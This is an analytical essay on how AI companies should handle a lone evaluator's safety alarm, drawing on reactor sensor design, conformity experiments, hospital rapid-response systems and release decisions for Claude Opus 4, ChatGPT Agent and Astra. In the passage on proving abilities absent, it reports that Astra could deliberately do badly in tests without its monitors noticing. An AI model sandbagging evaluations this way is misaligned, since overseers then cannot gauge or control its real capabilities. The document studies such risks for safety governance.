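The unilateralist's curse is a good argument against giving each evaluator a final veto over ordinary releases. It is a weaker argument against letting each of them trigger a hold, because the curse does less damage when someone can undo the action. It hardly applies to escalation. One remedy in the paper is for people to hand the decision to the group or to one person in it, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". An evaluator who reports a danger and accepts the chief executive's decision is following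 that remedy.

Another remedy is for each person to set a higher bar for acting alone. In the paper's model, two agents who could each act alone should do so only if the benefit looks larger than about half a standard deviation, and four agents should require a full one. Someone with a veto should likewise assume she is the most pessimistic person in the group and judge the danger on that basis. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors reason in the same way. This reduces mistakes, but a majority vote did better in the model of Bostrom and colleagues, which gave the two kinds of mistake similar weight.

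The paper also considers the objection that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The paper replies that people may remember the successes and forget the failures. But it concedes that if a group already discourages people from acting alone, telling them to conform would make this worse. That concession probably matters more than the unilateralist's curse in a safety review where everyone else wants to launch.

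The unilateralist's curse can also affect model releases. If five companies could each release a model with the same dangerous ability, the most optimistic company decides whether the public is exposed to it. A rule that makes each company slower to release would partly correct for this, even though it would look too cautious to any one of them.

### Two sensors out of four

Reactor designers have to decide how many sensors must raise an alarm before a nuclear plant shuts itself down. The NRC's training manual, *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, describes a common design in which four separate channels measure the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. The reactor keeps running if only one channel reads above 2,385 pounds per square inch, but if any two do, the system cuts the power that holds up the control rods, which fall into the core and stop the reaction.

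Suppose each of four sensors independently has a 1 per cent chance of missing a real danger and a 1 per cent chance of giving a false alarm. If one alarm were enough to trigger a shutdown, the system would shut down needlessly about 4 per cent of the time. Requiring two alarms reduces that to 0.06 per cent, and the system still misses only about 1 danger in 250,000. With sensors this accurate, requiring a second alarm adds very little risk of missing a danger, but it would add much more with human evaluators who each miss 40 per cent of dangers.

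The sensors also vote only with others that measure the same thing. If two pressure channels trip, normal temperature readings can't block the shutdown. A safety panel breaks this rule if it lets four people who tested coding outvote one who tested biology.

In the reactor's design, a lone alarm is sometimes enough to trigger a shutdown. Two kinds of neutron detector, used at low power, need only one alarm out of two, and an operator can shut down the reactor with either of two manual switches. A pressure channel signals danger by switching off, so one that loses power counts as a vote to shut down. In safety reviews of AI models, by contrast, a missing assessment tends not to count against release. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, and the release went ahead.

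### Evaluators who make the same mistakes

Four sensors are much better than one only if they fail separately, so the Westinghouse design gives each channel its own wiring and power supply. Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026), in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications*, warn that a realistic estimate of a backup's value has to include failures with a shared cause. NRC's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* analysed operating data from 1984 to 1998 for another company's reactors. Failures with a shared cause, mostly wear or parts that had drifted out of specification, accounted for about 99 per cent of the estimated chance that the shutdown system wouldn't work.

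AI evaluators can share faults in less visible ways. They may have trained together, used the same automated test, or asked the same AI model to grade the answers. Suppose the five evaluators respond as if they were one person in half of all reviews and judge independently in the other half. "Any one of five" then catches 79 per cent of dangerous models instead of 99 per cent. "Three of five" still catches 64 per cent, but it now holds 2.6 per cent of safe models, more than 20 times as many as before. A majority that shares a faulty test can therefore raise a false alarm. The NRC similarly warns that a shared software defect in digital safety systems can set off a needless shutdown as well as prevent a necessary one.

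Incentives have a similar effect. Suppose the four silent evaluators have bonuses that depend on the launch, and this makes each of them half as likely to flag any model, dangerous or safe. Their silence is then weaker evidence of safety. If the fifth evaluator has no such bonus and flags the model, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 6 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent if all five had spoken freely. But if the company pays her for each fault she finds, her false-alarm rate may rise, in which case her alarm should count for less.

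Hiring more evaluators who work the same way doesn't solve the problem. If the panel that responds as one person half the time grew from five evaluators to ten, the "any one" rule would catch 80 per cent of dangerous models instead of 79, but it would also hold 23 per cent of safe ones instead of 14. A different kind of check helped more in the reactor study. Adding an operator who could shut the reactor down by hand, and who failed to do so 1 per cent of the time, reduced the estimated chance of failure by 13 to 78 per cent, depending on the design.

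## What happens when anyone may trigger a review without giving reasons?

Rules for counting alarms don't help if the evaluator who sees the danger says nothing. Hospitals that let people call for help without first proving a case have received many more calls. It is much less certain that fewer patients were harmed as a result. People who hear too many false alarms can also learn to ignore real ones.

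### The effect of a single ally

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines matched a fourth in length. People who did this alone made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. Asch then put each student in a group of seven to nine in which everyone else was an actor. He had the actors all give the same wrong answer in 12 of 18 rounds. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), he reported that 123 students went along with the actors 37 per cent of the time.

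When one actor gave the right answer, the students made only a quarter as many mistakes. Their errors also fell, to 9 per cent, when the dissenting actor chose a line that was further off than the majority's. A lone alarm may therefore be useful even if it is mistaken, because it makes it easier for a colleague with a different worry to speak.

In *The power of social influence* (2023), Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people and found that the effect has lasted. The error rate was 33 per cent, and it fell to 25 per cent when they paid participants for correct answers.

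Experts on a safety panel know far more about their subject than Asch's students knew about lines, and they have more at stake, but the higher stakes may not make them more willing to dissent. Robert Baron and colleagues (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, asked people to pick a suspect out of a line-up after hearing others choose wrongly. Telling people that the task was important cut conformity from 33 to 16 per cent when the task was easy, but raised it from 35 to 51 per cent when the task was hard. Panel members also face a hard task when they decide whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon.

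An expert who defers to four colleagues on a hard question may be reasoning well, since their judgment is evidence. But if she reports their view as her own, the decision-maker counts the same evidence twice. A company can avoid this by having each evaluator write down a judgment before hearing anyone else's. Conformity fell sharply when Asch let students write their answers privately.

### Can a company appoint a dissenter?

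A company that assigns someone to dissent may benefit less than one with a sincere dissenter. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues Keith Brown and John Rogers compared the two kinds of dissenter in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001). Small groups discussed a personal-injury case. Some included a person who sincerely disagreed with the majority, and others included a devil's advocate, whom the experimenters had told to disagree. The groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions. A devil's advocate was less effective even when the group knew that she really held the view she had been told to argue.

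Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) found something similar in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, a study of 201 employees and managers. Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already think. A devil's advocate reduced this tendency somewhat, but real disagreement among members reduced it more.

These experiments measured how people thought and what information they sought, so they don't show that people made safer decisions. But they suggest that a company can't replace a worried evaluator with a red team it pays to object. Colleagues may discount a red team's objections because objecting is its job.

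### Why employees say nothing

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 85 per cent could recall at least one important concern they had felt unable to raise with a boss. The most common reason, given by 30 per cent, was fear that others would see them as a troublemaker or complainer. About a quarter thought that speaking up would change nothing, and slightly fewer feared punishment. The sample was small and drawn from several industries, so the exact percentages mean little for AI companies. Still, laws against retaliation address only the fear of punishment, which was not the most common reason for staying silent.

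*Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) describes some of the unwritten rules that employees follow, including that you need solid data or a solution before you speak up and that you shouldn't go over your boss's head. A company that requires evaluators to justify an alarm to their manager makes both rules official policy. If anyone may trigger a review without giving reasons, neither rule officially applies, though evaluators may not believe that.

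### Calling for help because you are worried

Hospitals have tried this for decades. Traditionally, a nurse who noticed that a patient on an ordinary ward was getting worse would call a junior doctor, who might call a senior one. Many hospitals now let nurses call a medical emergency team directly. Most of the criteria for calling are measurements, such as a very fast pulse, but staff may also call simply because they are worried.

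The largest early test was the MERIT trial, which Ken Hillman and colleagues (2005) published in the *Lancet* as *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*. They randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before. According to *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*, the researchers collected data for two months, trained staff in the hospitals with teams for four months, and measured results for six months. They counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care.

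| Per 1,000 admissions | Hospitals with a new team | Control hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to an emergency team | 8.7 | 3.1 |
| Cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions, combined | 5.31 | 5.86 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.31 | 1.64 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.06 | 1.18 |

Calls almost tripled, but the differences in harm were small enough to be due to chance. Even with permission to call, staff had called the team for only 30 per cent of the patients who met the criteria for a call and later went to intensive care.

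The trial may have been too small to detect a real benefit, because hospitals differed so much from one another, and it may also have been too short. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* describes a hospital that prepared its staff for 12 months, compared with four in the MERIT trial. They made about 49 calls per 1,000 surgical patients, more than five times the trial's rate, and long-term deaths fell. But that study followed a single hospital and did not assign patients at random.

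Hospitals kept or introduced medical emergency teams without waiting for better evidence. All 12 hospitals that received a team in the trial still had one in 2007, and five of the 11 control hospitals had introduced one by 2005, according to *Introduction of Medical Emergency Teams in Australia and New Zealand*.

### What later studies found

Many later studies compared a hospital before and after it introduced a rapid response team. *Rapid response systems in acute hospital care* describes one study in which unexpected deaths fell from 3.77 to 2.05 per 1,000 admissions, and another in which cardiac arrests fell by 65 per cent. It also lists studies that found no benefit, or the opposite.

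MERIT shows why such comparisons can mislead. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell during the trial across all hospitals combined, including those without a new team. Someone who had looked only at the hospitals with teams might have credited the teams with an improvement that was happening anyway.

A French study followed four hospitals in Montpellier, only one of which introduced a team. The proceedings of the *French Intensive Care Society, International congress* (2016) report that unexpected deaths at that hospital fell from 21.9 to 17.4 per 1,000 admissions, with no significant change at the other three. This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, although something else may have changed at the hospital with the team.

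Reviewers who combined the studies have disagreed. In *Rapid response systems*, Ritesh Maharaj and colleagues (2015) pooled 29 studies, mostly not randomised, and found about 13 per cent fewer deaths among adults in hospital and 35 per cent fewer cardiac arrests. An early review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, accepted only two trials, both randomised. *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome* explains that one of them, MERIT, found no significant effect and the other found fewer deaths, so Cochrane called the evidence inconclusive. Jennifer McGaughey and colleagues (2021) updated that review with 11 studies and concluded, with low certainty, that these systems may make little or no difference to deaths.

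Open triggers most likely help somewhat where hospital staff use them and the team responds well. An AI company should expect less from the trigger alone, because a hospital team can treat the patient on arrival, while a review panel can only advise someone or make a decision.

### Martha's Rule

Thirteen-year-old Martha Mills died of sepsis in an English hospital in 2021. Her parents had warned that she was getting worse, and a coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. In 2024, England's National Health Service (NHS) began introducing Martha's Rule, which lets a patient, relative or member of staff phone for an urgent review by a different team if they think the care team isn't responding to a patient's decline.

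The caller should normally speak to the care team first, but doesn't have to convince the team or give any evidence to the people who answer the phone. Under NHS England's core standards, the reviewer must be a suitably skilled clinician who isn't directly responsible for the patient's care, and the hospital must tell the caller what the review found.

By July 2026 people had made more than 19,000 calls, including a record 1,678 that month, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). NHS England's *Martha's Rule* gives the latest detailed results, which cover 16,160 calls up to May. Reviewers classed 31 per cent of them as concerning acute deterioration, meaning that the patient was rapidly getting worse. Of these, 2,965 (18 per cent of all calls) led to a change in treatment, which in 664 cases involved moving the patient to intensive care or another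 specialist service. Another 4,208 calls uncovered other clinical problems, such as delayed medicines.

The calls differ greatly depending on who makes them. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives the totals up to that month.

| Caller | Calls | Share about acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |

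If the NHS had accepted calls only from staff, the share about acute deterioration would have risen from 32 to 60 per cent, but it would have missed almost three-quarters of the calls about acute deterioration. AI evaluators are more like the staff than the families, since they have training and know what their colleagues have already checked. An AI company that let every employee and contractor trigger a review should expect a smaller share of alarms to be useful, but possibly more useful alarms in total.

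The families and staff also noticed problems that measurements did not show. Hospitals calculate an early warning score from signs such as heart rate and temperature, and a high score brings a doctor automatically. Between June 2025 and March 2026, 1,816 of the deterioration calls followed a score too low to bring a doctor. Of those calls, 69 per cent led to a transfer or other change in treatment, compared with 82 per cent when the score was high enough. These percentages exclude calls that the reviewer did not class as acute deterioration, so they overstate how often a worried caller was right when the score was low.

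### What the counts can't show

The figures show that people use the rule and that doctors often act after a call, but not how many lives it has saved. Some patients would have received the same treatment a few hours later without a call, and some treatments may have made no difference. One patient can also account for several calls. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule 2026/27* (2026) describes the data as management information and warns against comparing one report with another.

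Without a control group, it can even be unclear whether a result is good or bad. The NHS has described transfers to intensive care and other enhanced care as "potentially life-saving", while MERIT counted an unplanned admission to intensive care as a harm, because a better ward might have prevented it. Both views are reasonable, but the same admission would count as a success under one and a failure under the other.

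The counts also omit the people who never called. *Martha's Rule in Action* (2026), an interim evaluation by the NIHR Policy Research Unit in Quality, Safety and Outcomes, combined a study of three hospital trusts with a public survey and a review of earlier evidence. Only 32 per cent of people in the survey knew about the rule, and NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) reports that people with more education were four times as likely to know about it. The evaluation also found barriers for people who were isolated or disabled, or who had trouble with English. A new contractor at an AI company might likewise have the right to raise an alarm and not know it.

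NIHR's *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation*, a three-year study that began in July, should give better answers. It is designed to compare how hospitals apply the rule and how deaths and intensive care admissions change.

So far the calls have not overwhelmed hospitals. In March 2026, the 216 reporting sites received an average of five to six calls each. A pilot in the emergency departments of seven hospital trusts produced 69 calls in about half a year and needed no extra clinical staff. But individual hospitals can still have problems. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous nurse describes a hospital where a similar service had received five to ten calls a month for years. Once more people had heard of Martha's Rule, the service began to receive more complaints and questions about waiting times. The nurse wanted the NHS to give those callers somewhere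 else to go.

### Toyota's stop cord

A worker on a Toyota assembly line who notices a fault pulls a cord to summon a team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work area, and stops only if the leader hasn't dealt with the problem by then. Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant reported that each worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and that about one of those pulls stopped the line.

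The cord combines escalation by default with a delayed hold. When a worker pulls it, the team leader comes before anyone asks for reasons, and production stops if the leader can't resolve the problem in time. In most AI safety reviews, by contrast, the model launches on schedule unless someone acts. The comparison is limited, since a team leader can often see a loose bolt at once, while a dispute about a model's dangerous abilities may take weeks to resolve.

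### When people stop listening

Hospitals also show how an alarm can become useless. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive care patients over 31 days. Most of the more than 2.5 million alarms were silent, but each bed still averaged 187 audible alarms a day. The team checked 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89 per cent of them false.

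Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital to study alarms and response times. Of the alarms they examined, 87 per cent in intensive care and 99 per cent on an ordinary ward required no action. Nurses took longer to respond when they had heard more needless alarms in the previous two hours. They may have been busier, but some had probably also learned to expect that nothing was wrong.

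James Bliss and colleagues found the same habit in a laboratory study of 138 students, *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995). About 90 per cent of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were real. If a quarter of the alarms were real, they answered about a quarter.

With people like this in charge, an open trigger could make a company less safe. Suppose evaluators who must justify their alarms raise 10, of which 5 are real, and executives properly investigate half. They catch 2.5 real dangers on average. If an open trigger produces 40 alarms, of which 8 are real, and executives properly investigate a fifth, they catch only 1.6 on average, even though the evaluators reported more real dangers. The FDA faces the same risk because it receives so many uninformative drug-safety reports.

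In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) looked for this effect outside the laboratory. They compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, allowing for differences such as storm strength and time of day. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between areas, deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher.

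Simmons and Sutter's study covers real deaths, so it is stronger evidence than an experiment with students, but it didn't observe whether people ignored the warnings. In *"Cry Wolf" Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues asked 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States what they did when they received a warning. They found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter, and that people thought warnings were more accurate than they were. People may misremember what they did in a storm, though, so the survey weakens Simmons and Sutter's explanation without refuting their result.

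The more likely danger for an AI company is that a few false alarms a year will convince its chief executive that the next one will be false too, as in the tornado case. The company is unlikely to suffer the fatigue that comes from 187 alarms a day.

### Careless and strategic alarms

If anyone can trigger a review without giving reasons, some people will do it carelessly, and others may do it for their own benefit. An evaluator might request a review before every launch so that nobody can blame her later, or an engineer might request one to delay a rival team's product. Such misuse is more tempting when a request automatically holds a release for two weeks than when it only takes an hour of a senior person's time.

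The usual remedies for groundless alarms, such as a time limit on reviews, don't require the evaluator to prove anything in advance. If a reviewer has to answer within three days, a groundless alarm can't block a launch for a month. The company must also decide what happens if the three days pass without an answer. Making the release wait, as it would on Toyota's line, gives the manager a reason to answer, because a manager could defeat an alarm that lapses by doing nothing.

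Another remedy is to name the person who must reply. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968) let students overhear what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before it ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. An alarm sent to a committee's shared inbox may be neglected in the same way. A named person can also ask the evaluator what worried her and help her work out her reasons after she has raised the alarm. And a reply gives evaluators some reason to think that speaking up isn't futile. The researchers studying Martha's Rule found that hospitals needed to do better at telling callers what had happened.

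A company can also keep a record of each evaluator's past alarms. An evaluator who wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe models has about an 8 per cent chance of raising three or more false alarms over 20 such models. For an evaluator who wrongly flags 20 per cent, the chance is about 79 per cent. So 20 safe models are enough to give a fair idea of who raises too many false alarms.

Evaluators' track records are almost no help in identifying who notices real dangers. If 2 per cent of models are dangerous, 20 reviews will usually include none, so an evaluator who never raises an alarm will have a perfect record. A company that based bonuses on these records would be rewarding people for keeping quiet. Airports partly solve this problem by sometimes adding a fake image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag to see whether the screener spots it. An AI company could similarly give its evaluators an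 occasional model that it had deliberately made dangerous, in a secure test environment, and record who raises the alarm.

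## When have AI companies acted on a danger they could not prove?

Letting an evaluator raise an alarm without proof achieves little if the person who receives it will act only on proof. Anthropic and OpenAI have both acted without proof of danger, usually by adding safeguards to a model and still releasing it. Some researchers want to go further and always require the developer to prove that a model is safe, but Anthropic moved in the opposite direction in February 2026.

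### Claude Opus 4 passes a test and gets safeguards anyway

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, after Apollo Research had advised it not to deploy an early version. Anthropic applied a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic science education obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this.

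In one test, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. A control group could use only the internet, while others could also use Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25 per cent and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, which Anthropic reported as a 2.53-fold improvement. This was below 2.8, the limit of acceptable risk in Anthropic's own analysis, so Opus 4 passed. Every participant also made at least one critical mistake.

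Anthropic still thought 2.53 was too close to rule out the danger. With groups this small and scores that varied by 13 points either way, the true figure had roughly a one-in-three chance of being above 2.8. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also saw substantially more risk in parts of the process, and some outside testers said Opus 4 performed differently from any model they had tested before.

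Proof of danger would have been much harder to get. Anthropic associated significant extra risk with a fivefold improvement, but *Claude 4 You* pointed out that five times 25 per cent is 125 per cent, which is more than the measure allows. Someone at Anthropic replied that the company knew this measure had a ceiling and used several others.

Doubt was enough to require the stricter protections. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the policy at the time required them unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model tested at the same time, scored 1.70 and kept the ordinary protections.

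The precaution cost money and inconvenienced some users. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to stop people stealing the model, and added classifiers, programs that read questions and answers and block dangerous ones about biological weapons. In research, the first generation raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and made Claude refuse about 1 extra harmless question in 260, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The next version added only about 1 per cent to computing costs. Anthropic had started preparing the protections before it knew whether Opus 4 would need them, which made it much easier to use them at launch while still unsure.

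### ChatGPT Agent and the danger of small steps

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI conceded in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that this model could do so.

The test results were mixed. ChatGPT Agent did no better than earlier models at solving problems in virology experiments. It beat them at correcting faulty laboratory instructions, but scored below the typical expert. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that required a thorough search of the literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly help graduate students who had laboratory experience, but that beginners would still need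 practical skills and that some of its mistakes could set people back by months.

A lower classification would have been defensible. OpenAI was cautious because its previous models had already been close to the threshold, and several small improvements could together carry a model across it. That reasoning matters to a lone evaluator, because if she has to show that each new model is clearly more dangerous than the last, she may lose every time while the danger grows. Ten successive gains of 5 per cent, none of them alarming by itself, compound to 63 per cent.

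Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) reports that the safeguards for ChatGPT Agent included refusing prompts that might be meant to help someone make a biological weapon and sending suspicious requests to experts for review. The refusals will also have affected some honest biologists. An OpenAI staff member said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such measures. OpenAI's *GPT-5* uses almost the same wording to justify the same precaution for the company's next major model.

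The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting without definitive evidence. But *ChatGPT Agent* objected that OpenAI's security standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly refute a claim to have met it. OpenAI had taken uncertainty into account when it judged the danger, but outsiders still had to trust the company about the safeguards.

### Astra: the doubt that proved right

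OpenAI's highest level, Critical, applies to a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this ability in Astra, and it paused only the internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI also told the US government it would delay the release.

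By 1 September, OpenAI had proof of the danger. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running the browser. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence before acting, staff could have spent more than three weeks working on a Critical model under weaker security.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it announced the doubt. It had not published a release date beforehand, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay. At first, only a small group of testers was to get Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring the model for unauthorised actions had a "significant compute cost".

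In all three cases, the company acted without first requiring the people who were worried to prove the danger. But each company adopted the doubt as its own position, so none of these was a case of one evaluator warning alone.

### Should the developer always have to prove safety?

Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer and colleagues argued in *Affirmative Safety* (2024) that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that their work keeps certain risks below limits set by a regulator. The evidence could cover a model's behavior, internal workings and training, and the company's security and emergency plans. This rule is attractive partly because the developer has most of the evidence and earns most of the profit, while the public would suffer much of the harm. An outsider who had to prove danger would often need documents that only the developer could provide.

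A developer would usually meet this burden with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen, describes four arguments it might rest on: that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, that it would behave well even if it could cause one, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe.

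Under this rule a lone evaluator has to point to a step in the argument that the evidence doesn't support, but she doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous. The developer then has to repair that step. Suppose the safety case for the model in the earlier example rests on the claim that it can't help a novice make a biological weapon. The biosecurity tester's three worrying sessions count against that claim. The developer could repeat the sessions with real novices, who wouldn't accidentally supply expertise of their own. It could also abandon the claim and argue that its safeguards would block this kind of help, which is roughly what Anthropic did with Opus 4.

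The tester would not have a veto, because whoever judges the safety case could accept the repaired argument even if she still disagreed. Clymer and his co-authors also suggested that reviewers consider a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. A lone objector would be an obvious person to write it.

### Can anyone prove that an ability is absent?

The main difficulty with this rule is that testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but can never quite show that it lacks one. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in a fraction *p* of sessions. The chance that *n* sessions in a row are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 300 harmless sessions rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 1 per cent. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 harmless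 sessions, and even those would cover only the kinds of request the testers had thought of.

Tests can also understate a model's ability. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT Agent, the product apparently changed and began answering some questions after about 15 seconds of reasoning, without its usual long searches. Its scores on those questions fell below o3's. OpenAI also found that, when researchers pushed Astra to do so, it could deliberately do badly in tests without its monitors detecting it.

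Anthropic separates tests that rule an ability out from tests that rule it in. A model that does badly on the first kind is probably safe, but doing well doesn't prove that it is dangerous. Proving danger usually takes trials with human volunteers, which are much harder to run. As models improve, more of them will do well on the first kind of test, and until someone finishes the second kind, what happens will depend on who bears the burden of persuasion.

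A developer can avoid part of this problem by relying on safeguards in its safety case, as Anthropic did, but nobody can prove that safeguards are unbreakable either. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick Astra into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, the model refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, leaving other defences to catch the rest. A rule that demanded certainty would block every capable model. Putting the burden of proof on the developer is workable only if someone also states how much risk is acceptable and how strong the evidence has to be. Courts, for example, require stronger proof for a criminal charge than for a civil claim.

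### What caution costs users

Safeguards and delays also hurt people who would have used a model well. Astra can help defenders fix flaws as well as help criminals exploit them, so making defenders wait may leave some systems vulnerable longer. OpenAI expected its safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to cybersecurity.

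These losses are part of the harm done by a needless hold, so danger must be more likely before a hold is justified. But they are a better argument for precise safeguards than for ignoring doubts about safety. Anthropic, for example, exempts some organisations from its biology classifiers after checking who they are, so a vaccine laboratory can keep its access even though the company is worried about terrorists.

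### If one careful company stops

Anthropic's 2026 policy makes a different argument against pausing, one that gets stronger the longer the pause lasts. If a careful company stops alone, companies with weaker protections set the pace, and the careful company loses influence and the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Its pause could therefore make the world less safe. Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

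Whether the argument holds depends on how much ground the pause gives up. Suppose a careful company is in the lead, and releasing its model now carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe. A pause would cut that to 1 per cent, but with probability *q* it would let a careless rival take the lead, with a risk of 5 per cent. The overall risk after a pause, in percentage points, is then

(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 5 = 1 + 4*q*

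which is below 2 as long as *q* is less than 25 per cent. A year's pause might well exceed that. A two-week hold to examine one evaluator's alarm probably wouldn't, unless the race was extremely close.

In August 2026, Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and four days later OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI still released Astra in early September, so a short, partial pause evidently didn't stop it from competing. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. If he is right, caution can also help a company compete by keeping its researchers.

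Another weakness of the argument is that every company can use it. If each one continues because the others might, none stops, even if all of them would prefer a joint pause. GovAI accepted that this problem is real but argued that if only collective action can solve it, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. It also argued that a pause by one company might have been a credible signal that prompted governments to act.

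The competition argument also does little to settle who should bear the burden of proof inside a company. A company could require its launch team to prove that a model is safe, find that the team has failed, and release the model anyway because of a rival. Its leaders would at least know they were taking a risk they had not ruled out.

### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle, which forbids an action until someone proves it safe, gives no guidance because acting and not acting both carry risks. A regulator that waits for more evidence before approving a new drug protects patients from side effects, but some people may die of the disease the drug would have treated. The principle therefore forbids both approving the drug and waiting.

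The same goes for Astra. In August, nobody could prove that it was safe to release it or to withhold it from defenders. Someone who says "when in doubt, don't release" has already decided to ignore the danger of withholding it.

One reply is that the two dangers often differ in size and in how easily people can recover from them. A month's delay usually means losing a month of benefits, but a company can't take back instructions for a weapon once a model has given them out. Sunstein himself accepted special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that people also consider the drawbacks of those precautions. His objection is therefore weakest against a short delay to guard against a possible catastrophe. It is much stronger if waiting could also lead to a catastrophe, as Anthropic fears when a careless rival is close behind.

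A burden of persuasion can also be milder than the principle Sunstein attacked. If the developer has to show only that the risk is probably acceptable, most models will pass. And a company rarely has to choose between releasing a model without restrictions and withholding it. In these cases, the companies released all three models with extra safeguards, reducing the danger of release without accepting all the danger of withholding them.

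### What Anthropic has to show since February 2026

When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it changed both what it has to show and who needs convincing.

| | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic has to show | That the model is far enough below a threshold, or that safeguards keep the risk acceptable | How large the risk is, and why the benefits justify it |
| Who needs convincing | Mainly its own decision-makers | Its decision-makers, and also staff, outside reviewers and the public |
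| The part rivals play | A footnote allowed weaker protections if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones | Anthropic may openly argue that its models add little to the risk from the whole industry |
| What happens if it can't show that the risk is acceptable | It adds safeguards or pauses | It has to admit that the risk is significant, but can usually proceed |

Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain or improve them whatever its rivals do, so another model like Opus 4 should still get them. The change matters more for future dangers that need safeguards Anthropic can't yet provide. Anthropic can now publish its reasons for going ahead with a model that poses such a danger, and most readers have no power to stop the release. The company has said it would prefer outside bodies to decide whether each developer's argument is good enough, but it would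 need governments or other companies to help create those bodies. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

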